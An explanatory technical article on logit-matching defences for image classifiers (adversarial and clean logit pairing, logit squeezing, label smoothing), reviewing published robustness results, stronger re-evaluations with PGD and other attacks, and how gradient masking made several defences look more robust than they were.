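# Logit matching as a defence for neural networks: what it does and does not make safer

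## Logits, adversarial attacks and adversarial training

Logit matching is a family of methods for training neural networks. A network that sorts images into classes produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and ordinary training pushes the score of the correct class above the rest. Logit matching adds a penalty for outputs that are far from a chosen target. The target may be the same network's outputs on another image, a different network's outputs, or a less confident set of scores. The term covers penalties on probabilities as well as on raw logits.

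Researchers proposed most of these methods as defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly and deliberately altered so that the network gets them wrong. Other methods aim to make predictions steadier on noisy images, or to make the network's confidence better match how often it is right. A method that achieves one of these aims may not help with the others.

### From logits to probabilities

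Take a network that chooses between cat, dog and fox, and that gives a photograph the logits (5, 2, 1). The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The three exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 (they sum to one before rounding). The network predicts "cat".

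During training, a loss measures how bad that answer is. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Here it is about 0.07 if the photograph shows a cat and about 3.07 if it shows a dog.

Cross-entropy with a label looks at one probability only. To compare two whole distributions $p$ and $q$, most matching methods use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

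$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and the order of the two matters.

Adding 10 to every logit gives (15, 12, 11). Each exponential grows by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the probabilities don't change. The KL divergence between the old and new outputs is zero, but the squared distance between the two sets of logits is 10² + 10² + 10² = 300. Penalizing logit distance can therefore discourage a change that affects neither the network's answer nor its confidence.

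Halving every logit, by contrast, changes the probabilities. The logits (2.5, 1, 0.5) give about 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10, so the network still answers "cat" but is much less sure. The KL divergence from the original distribution to the new one is about 0.14 (0.21 in the other order), and the squared logit distance is only 7.5. The harmless shift has a squared logit distance forty times as large, even though halving the logits lowered the network's confidence by about 20 percentage points and the shift didn't change it.

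Halving a network's logits on every possible image, clean or altered, would not change any of its decisions, so the same adversarial examples would still fool it. Smaller logits alone are therefore not evidence that a network is safer. This matters because the most visible effect of several defences is to shrink the logits.

### What the attacker may do

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input that someone has designed to cause a mistake but that a human would still see as valid. Such inputs are easy to make because small changes add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this for a weighted sum of $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$. If the attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves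 by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so an invisible change to each can change the total a lot. The same paper reports changing a well-known image classifier's answer with an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

Random noise of the same size has far less effect, since its contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether training on noise protects a network. On handwritten digits, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples. Networks trained with random noise misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while one trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9%. The 17.9% figure holds only against a simple one-step attack, but the warning that training on noise gives little protection against adversarial examples has held up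 well.

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) breaks down into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so a network's accuracy against the best targeted attack is at least as high as its accuracy against the best untargeted attack. This matters for *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018), one of the best-known results in the field, which reported only targeted attacks in its experiments on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

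The attacker is usually limited by a perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, which is the largest change allowed to the input. This change is most often measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or eight steps on a 255-step brightness scale. Real attackers do not respect such limits, and Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model highly limited. They still defend it as a minimum test, because a network that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

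NIST (2025), the American standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one by someone with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. The attacks below depend on access to the network's weights, which lets the attacker compute gradients. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to send it inputs and read the outputs. Kannan and colleagues use the term for a considerably weaker attacker, who cannot send queries and must build adversarial examples on another network and hope they also work on the target. White-box tests are more informative because a network that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one who knows less, while the reverse does not follow.

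Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. Ideally the attack would be the worst possible one within the budget, but nobody can compute that for a large network, so every measured figure is an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy. A weak attack makes the defence look more robust than it is, and so does gradient masking, where gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial examples still exist.

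### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made into a benchmark.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives for each pixel the direction that would make the network's answer worse.
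3. Move every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Pull any pixel that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the limit, and return to step 2.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the pulling back, $\theta$ for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct label:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and steps of size 2, with seven steps during training and twenty for their hardest test. They also ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. The clustering is decent evidence for this, but it cannot rule out rare weak spots that gradient steps seldom reach. Evaluators now commonly use AutoAttack,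 an ensemble of four attacks.

One network in their results shows how much measured accuracy depends on the choice of attack. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Accuracy was 64.2% when the attack images came from a separately trained copy of the network, and 86.0% when they came from a copy without any defensive training. The network's weights and the perturbation budget were the same for every attack.

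### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the defence against which any logit-matching method has to measure itself. The idea is to attack the current network at every training step and teach it the correct labels for the resulting images. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

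In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most. PGD solves this problem approximately. In the outer minimum, the defender adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss as low as possible, on average over the training data. Because the weights keep changing, old adversarial examples become less effective, and the procedure has to generate new ones for every batch. Many later versions modify the original formula. For instance, Kannan and colleagues got better results by training on clean and attacked images together.

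Adversarial training makes networks much more robust. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) compared two networks on CIFAR-10. The normally trained one scored 95.01% on clean images and 0.00% under twenty-step PGD, while the adversarially trained one scored 87.25% and 45.84%. Results have since improved, but slowly. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks whose entries then ran to 2024. The best on CIFAR-10 reached 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual budget of 8/255. The leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models for that budget had clean accuracy averaging 7.6 points below that of normally trained networks of the same or a similar design.

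Adversarial training also takes more computing time. Each step of PGD needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary weight update. An attack of $k$ steps followed by one update therefore takes roughly $k+1$ times as long as a normal training step. Shafahi and colleagues measured 780 minutes for normal training and 5,418 for adversarial training with seven steps, a factor of about seven. On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues needed 53 graphics processors and about six days.

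Adversarial training can be done with less computation. Shafahi and colleagues get the gradient for the pixels from the same backward pass that updates the weights, and train on each batch several times in a row so that the perturbation can build up. With eight repeats, they reached 46.82% accuracy under twenty-step PGD after 785 minutes of training, with slightly lower clean accuracy. In 2018, however, adversarial training still required the full amount of computation, so a logit penalty that needed no attack during training looked attractive.

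### Four properties that go by the name of safety

Robust accuracy measures how well a network resists deliberate attempts to cause errors. Robustness to natural corruption is how well it handles fog, blur, sensor noise and compression, which nobody has optimised against it. The usual test of this applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths and averages the errors.

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it gets 70% of images right among those it classifies with 70% confidence. The halving example shows that calibration can improve without any gain in robustness. If the network is right on 74% of the images to which it gives logits like (5, 2, 1), halving those logits corrects its calibration on those images, but every adversarial example still fools it.

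Another task is detecting unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, inputs, such as a picture of a house number given to a network trained only on animals. None of the network's classes is correct for such an input, so the useful response is a warning. Detectors are often scored by AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random normal one; guessing gives 50%. Detection is easily confused with accuracy on familiar classes in a new style, such as sketches of dogs, which the network should still classify.

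Adversarial training can make a network less safe in other ways. In *PixMix*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) tested an ImageNet network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 8/255. Its mean corruption error was 92.6, compared with 78.2 for a normal network, and its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was 69.8%, compared with 79.7%. Its calibration was worse on clean images, with an error of 15.5 compared with 5.6, but better on corrupted ones, with an error of 10.2 compared with 12.0.

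The network did worse on corrupted images partly because it was a weaker classifier overall, since its error on clean images had nearly doubled, from 23.9% to 45.5%. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) correct for this by dividing accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones. The corrected score was 0.62 for 11 adversarially trained models and 0.66 for their normal counterparts, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all 326 image models in the study, adversarial robustness had no statistically significant correlation with corruption robustness or with calibration. They did not test detection of unfamiliar inputs. A good result on one property is therefore weak evidence about the others, so each needs to be tested separately.

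### What gets matched to what

All logit-matching methods add a term of the same shape to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, D(\text{outputs}, \text{target})$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual loss on the labels, although some versions drop it. $D$ is a distance, most often squared logit distance or KL divergence, and $\lambda$ is its weight. Logit squeezing and label smoothing pull every output towards a fixed, less confident target. The other methods differ mainly in which two outputs they compare.

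| Pair | Typical method | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|
| Two different clean inputs | Clean logit pairing | Robust accuracy without the cost of attacks |
| A clean input and its attacked version | Adversarial logit pairing | Higher robust accuracy than adversarial training alone |
| Noisy or altered copies of one input | Consistency losses | Steady predictions under noise and corruption |
| A teacher network and a student network | Distillation | Passing on accuracy or robustness |
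| A language model in training and a fixed reference model | KL penalty | Limiting how far training changes the model |

Virtual-logit Matching (ViM) has no row because it is a score for detecting unfamiliar inputs and not a training penalty.

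## Logit pairing, logit squeezing and label smoothing

In 2018, Kannan and colleagues introduced adversarial logit pairing, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing. These penalties seemed to offer either robustness without the extra computation of adversarial training or much more robustness for the same computation. Other researchers made similar claims for label smoothing, an older technique for improving accuracy. Stronger attacks later removed nearly all the robustness of clean pairing, squeezing and smoothing, and most of adversarial pairing's apparent advantage over adversarial training.

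### Four penalties

Adversarial logit pairing compares each clean image $x_i$ in a batch of $m$ with its attacked copy $\tilde x_i$. If $f(x)$ stands for the network's logits, the loss is

$$L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|f(x_i)-f(\tilde x_i)\big\|^2$$

Here $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked images. That loss trains the network to label both a photograph of a cat and its attacked copy "cat", but it treats the two like photographs of different cats. The pairing term adds the information that they are versions of the same photograph. Kannan and colleagues also tried matching probabilities with KL divergence, in both orders, but got better results with logit distance on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They suggest this may be because only logit distance penalises shifting all the logits by the same amount.

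Clean logit pairing takes two clean images at random, usually from different classes:

$$L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\big\|f(x_i)-f(x_{i+m/2})\big\|^2$$

Pairing the logits of unrelated images began as a control experiment, to find out how much the penalty does when the pairs are meaningless. Although a cat and a dog should get different logits, the network can lower the penalty by making all its logits smaller, without confusing the two. If a cat gets (5, 2, 1) and a dog gets (1, 5, 2), the squared distance between them is 26. Halving both sets of logits cuts it to 6.5 and changes neither answer.

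Kannan and colleagues suspected that this shrinking was what mattered, so they also penalised the size of the logits directly. They called this logit squeezing:

$$L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|f(x_i)\|^2$$

(Versions differ on whether to square the norm.)

Label smoothing changes the labels. Normally the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With $K$ classes and a smoothing factor $\alpha$, the target for class $k$ becomes

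$$\tilde y_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With three classes and $\alpha = 0.3$, label smoothing gives a cat photograph the target (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct logit's lead over the others grows, so the lead can grow without limit. The smoothed loss is lowest when the correct logit leads each of the others by ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1, and rises if the lead grows further. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) found that the logits of a normally trained CIFAR-10 network ran from about −5 to 15. With $\alpha = 0.9$ they ran from −0.08 to 0.7, a range close to the lead of 0.75 that minimises the smoothed loss.

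Clean logit pairing, logit squeezing and label smoothing add almost no training time. Adversarial logit pairing still needs an attack on every batch to make the attacked copies of the inputs.

### The original results

The table gives the white-box accuracies that Kannan and colleagues reported under PGD and related attacks. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs, and the MNIST budget uses a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

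| Dataset and budget | Adversarial training | Adversarial logit pairing | Best penalty without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.2% | 96.4% | 86.4% (squeezing) |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 44.4% | 46.9% | 39.1% (clean pairing) |
| ImageNet, 16/255, targeted | 3.9% | 27.9% | not reported |

On the two small datasets, adversarial pairing raised robust accuracy by about three points. On ImageNet it raised robust accuracy sevenfold, with a clean accuracy of 72%. A second network design reached 30.2% robust accuracy with adversarial pairing, compared with 1.6% with label smoothing. The pairing results were by far the best white-box results on ImageNet at the time, but the attacks used to measure them took at most ten steps.

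Squeezing, which doesn't use attacks in training, came surprisingly close to adversarial training on MNIST, within seven points, with a small fraction of the computation. However, the best runs of clean pairing and squeezing also added random Gaussian noise to the training images, and noise alone raised accuracy under PGD attack on MNIST from nearly 0% to around 25%. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no proof of robustness and warned that someone might develop attacks against their work.

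### When smaller logits would help

Shrinking the logits can make a network more robust only if something else changes too. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, showed this with a simple estimate. (Shafahi also led the work on free adversarial training.) Let $z_y$ be the logit of the correct class and $z_j$ that of a wrong one. The attack succeeds when $z_j$ overtakes $z_y$. Suppose the logits change in a straight line as the pixels change. If the attacker moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction, the gap between the two logits closes by $\epsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of the difference between their gradients, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all pixels. The perturbation needed is therefore

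$$\epsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\|_1}$$

The cat photograph has logits (5, 2, 1), so the gap between cat and dog is 3. If the gradient norm is 100, the attacker needs a perturbation of 3/100 = 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 7.65 steps out of 255. That is just inside the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so the attack succeeds. Halving all the logits reduces the gap to 1.5, but it also halves the gradient norm to 50, so the attacker still needs a perturbation of 1.5/50 = 0.03.

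The model becomes more robust only if the gradient difference shrinks by a larger factor than the logit gap. If the gap is 2 and the norm of the gradient difference is 50, for example, the attacker needs a perturbation of 0.04, or about 10/255, which exceeds the usual budget. The gradient difference can shrink because the gradients get smaller or because they become more aligned, so that lowering the correct logit also lowers the wrong ones.

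An experiment by Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, supports the halving argument. They added a function at the end of their networks to cap the logits. The networks stayed vulnerable whenever the inputs to this function were large, no matter how small the resulting logits were.

For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the linear estimate predicted 54.97% accuracy under a one-step attack, and Shafahi and colleagues measured 56.22%. On MNIST it predicted 56.73%, but they measured 95.25%. They call the estimate a good ballpark figure, which overstates its accuracy given the MNIST result. The MNIST perturbation budget is almost ten times larger, and a linear approximation is inaccurate over that distance. The estimate also can't predict the result of a many-step attack, because it uses only the gradient at the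 original image.

Shafahi and colleagues also found that adversarial training shrinks both parts of the fraction, the gradients far more than the gaps. So they asked whether forcing the logits down would shrink the gradients too. It didn't when they trained on clean images alone. MNIST networks trained with label smoothing and no noise scored 0.00% under 40-step PGD at smoothing factors of 0.2, 0.75 and 0.95. A squeezed network trained without noise also scored 0.00%, but it classified only 64.14% of clean digits correctly, so its training had partly failed.

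Adding Gaussian noise to the training images made both squeezing and smoothing more accurate under the same attack. Squeezing with noise reached 79.13%, and smoothing with noise reached 83.60% after very long training, compared with at most 14% for noise alone and 93.20% for adversarial training. The proposed explanation is that the penalties flatten the network's response only at the training images, while attacked images lie slightly outside the normal range, and that training on noisy copies extends the flatness to the area around each training image. This is plausible, but a flat region around each image would also leave a gradient attack with nothing to follow, so it is impossible to tell from PGD figures alone whether the robustness is real.

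Shafahi and colleagues claimed to beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Their best squeezed network scored 52.55% under twenty-step PGD and 92.68% on clean images, compared with 45.84% and 87.25% for the adversarially trained network. But when they ran longer attacks on a similar squeezed network, its accuracy fell from 49.73% at twenty steps to 40.94% at 1,000. They conceded that it was then less robust than the adversarially trained network, and instead emphasised its training speed, clean accuracy and resistance to weaker attacks.

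On CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, they also reported 26.00% accuracy after 200 attack steps, against 16.50% for an adversarially trained network. That network had trained on two-step attacks, which the paper elsewhere describes as weak.

### The released ImageNet network

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released with their code. They kept the same perturbation budget and the same kind of targeted attack but let PGD run for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and on 98.6% of the images the network predicted the wrong class that the attacker had picked at random. Untargeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The weakness wasn't hard to find, since raising the number of steps in the released test code from 20 to 100 was enough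 to cut accuracy significantly.

In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released network but said that other, unreleased networks had produced the figures in their paper. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) add in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that the network Engstrom and colleagues tested had learned its labels from clean images only, while the original paper mainly recommended pairing on top of adversarial training. Nobody in this exchange therefore refuted the 27.9%. But it is not good evidence of robustness, because it rests on networks that outsiders could not examine and on attacks of at most ten steps, and the released network shows how little such attacks can reveal.

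Engstrom and colleagues also raised three objections to the method and its evaluation:

- Adversarial training minimises the loss on worst-case images only. Adversarial logit pairing also applies the classification loss to clean images, which changes the problem that the training solves.
- The attacks used in training were targeted. They looked for perturbations that made some chosen wrong class likely, when the theory calls for the perturbation that raises the loss most.
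- The paper tried to show robustness only against targeted attacks, which is the weaker claim.

Kannan and colleagues used targeted attacks because an untargeted attack on ImageNet can succeed by making the model mistake one breed of dog for a similar one, which hardly matters. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this is a reason to judge attacks by whether they hit a target, but that a defence still has to withstand untargeted attacks, which are easier to carry out.

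Later results support the first two objections unevenly. On MNIST, Mosbach and colleagues found that pairing worked as well when the classification loss used only clean images. They also compared training with untargeted and targeted attacks on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. With a mixture of clean and attacked images, untargeted training gave better robust accuracy, 17.9% against 9.4%. With attacked images only, untargeted training gave worse robust accuracy, 12.5% against 16.3%, but that network had barely learned the task and classified only 19.6% of clean images correctly.

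### Larger steps and ten thousand restarts

Mosbach and colleagues carried out the broadest re-test. They trained their own networks, following the published recipe with Gaussian noise, because Kannan and colleagues had not released any trained with clean pairing or squeezing. They then searched for the step size and number of steps that most lowered each network's accuracy, and repeated the attack from many random starting points. They counted an image as correctly classified only if the network got it right on every attempt.

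On MNIST, the default attack took 40 steps of 2.55 brightness levels each, within a budget of 76.5 levels (equal to the 0.3 above). The stronger attack took 200 steps of 50 levels each.

| Training on MNIST | Default attack | Larger and more steps | With 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial pairing, labels on clean images only | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
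| Adversarial training, mixed images | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% |
| The same with adversarial pairing | 97.2% | 95.3% | 89.9% |
| Adversarial training, attacked images only | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| The same with adversarial pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

Clean pairing and squeezing lost almost all their accuracy under stronger attacks. The networks tested were not exact copies of the originals (the squeezed one scored 70.6% under the default attack, where Kannan and colleagues had reported 86.4%), but a fall to 5.0% leaves little doubt that the method fails.

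Adversarial pairing remained robust, even in the version that learned labels from clean images only. This is the best evidence that matching a clean image with its attacked copy produces real robustness, but it doesn't show an advantage over adversarial training. The paper's text reports a gain of 1.7 points over adversarial training for the clean-label version, but its table shows a gain of 0.7 or 0.9 points, depending on the comparison. Adding pairing to mixed adversarial training gained 1.7 points, while adding it to training on attacked images alone lost 2.3. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images and has a standard error of about one point, so most of these differences could easily be due to chance.

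On CIFAR-10 the perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual one, and every network did badly. The score fell from 27.0% to 1.7% with logit squeezing and from 2.8% to 0.0% with clean logit pairing. Adding adversarial logit pairing to mixed adversarial training raised the score from 7.3% to 10.5%, but adding it to training on attacked images only lowered the score from 6.7% to 6.4%.

Tiny ImageNet was the closest test of the original claim, and none of the results on it resembled a sevenfold gain. The accuracy of another network that Kannan and colleagues had released, fine-tuned for this dataset, dropped from 31.8% to 3.6%. When adversarial training used only attacked images and targeted attacks, adding pairing raised accuracy under attack by 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. The most robust network used pairing with mixed images and untargeted attacks. Its accuracy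 under attack was 20.1%, against 17.9% without pairing, but its clean accuracy was 37.4%, against 54.7%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often one expects to be attacked.

### Gradient masking

Squeezed networks looked robust under the default attack because of gradient masking. PGD follows the local slope of the loss, which works well if the loss rises smoothly towards an adversarial example. If the loss surface is full of small bumps, PGD can get stuck on top of the nearest one and miss an adversarial example elsewhere within the budget.

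Researchers look for gradient masking by plotting the loss surface. Mosbach and colleagues took an image and two random directions, each of which moves every pixel up or down by the same amount, and plotted the loss over a grid of points along those directions. The surfaces for clean pairing and squeezing on MNIST had many local peaks. Engstrom and colleagues used the gradient as one of the two directions and found that the released ImageNet network sometimes had a bumpier surface, with lower loss close to the image. The attack needed more steps than on an undefended network but still succeeded.

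Attacks can overcome this masking by taking large steps, which jump over small bumps in the loss, and by restarting many times, which raises the chance that one attempt begins on the right slope. Mosbach and colleagues recorded the final loss of 10,000 separate attempts on single images. With ten classes, a loss above −ln(0.1), or about 2.3, guarantees a misclassification, because the correct class has a probability below 10% and some other class must have a higher one. For some images, only a few of the attempts passed this threshold. An evaluator who made one attempt, or even a hundred, could easily have recorded those images as safe.

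The plots are only a hint, though. Adversarial pairing with clean labels on MNIST also produced a surface with a peak at the image, and that network withstood the strongest attack. A smooth plot can also mislead, because it shows only two of the several thousand directions an attacker can use. Shafahi and colleagues plotted the surface of a squeezed CIFAR-10 network along random directions, saw no bumps, and took this as a sign that they were not masking gradients. The same network's accuracy fell by almost nine points when the attack ran longer.

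Attacks that don't use the network's gradients can also miss its weaknesses. SPSA estimates the slope by trying random changes and comparing the results. It left the MNIST network trained with logit squeezing at 54.1% accuracy, while PGD with restarts brought it down to 5.0%. SPSA still climbs the loss surface step by step, so bumps can trap it too.

A sound test therefore combines several attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), drawing on the checklist of Carlini and colleagues, calls for attacks adapted to the defence, a diverse set of them, and a check that each has converged. As the cases above show, the evaluator should raise the number of steps until accuracy stops falling, try several step sizes, use many restarts, and include targeted attacks on several wrong classes even if the threat is untargeted. If a one-step attack does more damage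 than a twenty-step one, or if accuracy rises when the attack gets more steps, the attack is failing.

### Label smoothing under stronger attacks

Label smoothing also showed promising results and then failed re-tests. According to Shafahi and colleagues, it was introduced to the field in 2016 as a less computationally demanding substitute for defensive distillation, an early defence that trained one network on another's softened outputs. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) made the fullest case for it. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and with several kinds of network, smoothing generally improved accuracy under four established attacks. It also improved clean accuracy and added no training time.

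Summers and Dinneen (2019) at first saw a similar result in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*. A CIFAR-10 network trained with label smoothing and no adversarial examples had 41.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD, close to the 46.1% of adversarial training. Its accuracy fell to 34.4% with twenty steps and 7.2% with 1,000. On other datasets, twenty steps were enough to reduce accuracy to 0.2% (CIFAR-100) and 1.3% (SVHN).

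Fu and colleagues then ran a series of attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, using a budget of 8/255. The network had a smoothing factor of 0.9, the value that had looked best under PGD.

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| One step | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 73.15% | 51.14% |
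| Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| PGD from 20 deliberately varied starting points | 0.15% | 49.13% |

The first few rows already give reason to distrust the smoothed network's results. It did better against twenty steps than against ten or a single large step, whereas the adversarially trained network lost a little accuracy as the attacks improved, as it should. An evaluation that stopped at PGD with 40 steps would still have shown smoothing beating adversarial training by 22 points, with better clean accuracy as well.

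*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) explains what goes wrong. An attacker usually tries to raise the strongest wrong logit and lower the correct one by following the sum of the two gradients. Smoothing trains the network to give all the wrong classes the same score, which flattens their gradients. The gradient of the correct logit then dominates the sum, and it may point the wrong way. In the paper's example, the attacker can move a single input by up to 2 in either direction. Moving it to +2 lowers the correct logit fastest, but the network still answers correctly there. The adversarial example lies at −2, and only the weaker gradient points towards it.

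Their attack gets around this by splitting the objective. It works on only one of the two logits for the first 20 of its 100 steps, switching logits at each restart, and on both for the remaining 80. A smoothed network's score fell from 10.86% under PGD to 0.00% under this attack. Ma and colleagues also tested three published defences that combine smoothing with some form of adversarial training. These scored 61% to 73% under PGD and 39% to 45% under the new attack. An ensemble of attacks reduced all three to about 36.5%, below the 44.5% of ordinary adversarial training.

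It is less clear how well smoothing defends against black-box attacks built on another network. Summers and Dinneen found that it helped. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed network kept 66.7% accuracy against examples made on a normally trained network, compared with 26.8% for a second normally trained network. Fu and colleagues concluded that smoothing cannot defend against such examples. The two studies used different networks, and neither result settles the question. Any protection would disappear once the attacker obtained the weights.

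Researchers still propose logit penalties as a replacement for adversarial training. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) combines a penalty on the variance of the logits with masking of parts of the input. It reports 87.64% clean accuracy, robust accuracy close to the 42.27% of TRADES (a well-known form of adversarial training), and much shorter training times. Its evaluation includes Auto-PGD, so the evidence is better than it was in 2018. Given the record of similar methods, though, researchers should test it against targeted attacks with many restarts before drawing any conclusion.

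### Adding a penalty to adversarial training

A more modest case for logit penalties is that they improve adversarial training at little extra cost. Summers and Dinneen argue for this, and start by taking adversarial logit pairing apart. For a clean image with logits $a$ and its attacked copy with logits $b$, the pairing penalty expands to

$$\|a-b\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2 - 2\,a\cdot b$$

The first two terms are logit squeezing, applied to both images, and only the last term rewards similarity. Adding plain squeezing to adversarial training, without pairing, recovered slightly more than half of the improvement that pairing had given. Adding further squeezing to a network that already used pairing made it worse. So a good part of the apparent benefit of matching came from shrinking the logits.

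They then built a stronger method out of separate pairing and squeezing terms, mild label smoothing, and training on blends of two images. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03, just under 8/255:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 45.3% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| With adversarial logit pairing | 74.0% | 48.5% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
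| With the combined method | 68.5% | 51.0% | 51.1% | 47.9% |

Under PGD, the combined method gained almost six points, and running the attack longer made no difference. Under SPSA, it gained 2.5 points, and pairing alone gained 0.7. SPSA did more damage than PGD to both networks with logit penalties, but not to the plain one. Summers and Dinneen accept that this probably means some gradient masking, of a kind that even 1,000 steps of PGD cannot detect, but they still consider the remaining gain real. They may be right, but the SPSA figures come from 1,000 images, so each has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The combined method also lost 7.3 points of clean accuracy.

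Kanai and colleagues ran a harder test, using targeted Auto-PGD with five restarts on two CIFAR-10 networks. Adversarial training alone scored 46.1% and 51.6%. Adding squeezing gave 47.4% and 51.4%, and adding smoothing gave 47.6% and 52.0%. The two penalties therefore changed the scores by between −0.2 and +1.5 points. Even these results slightly favour the penalties, because the researchers chose the best strength of each penalty separately for each attack and trained each network only once. TRADES scored 49.9% and 53.8% in the same test.

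The same experiments included networks without adversarial training, and all of them had 0.0% robust accuracy under the targeted attack, whatever the penalty. Yet under Square Attack, which searches at random and uses no gradients, smoothed networks without adversarial training had kept robust accuracies of 27.6% and 38.4%. Kanai and colleagues took this as evidence that logit penalties do more than hide gradients. Their targeted results count against that reading, because at every strength of smoothing they tried, the targeted attack found adversarial examples that the random search had missed.

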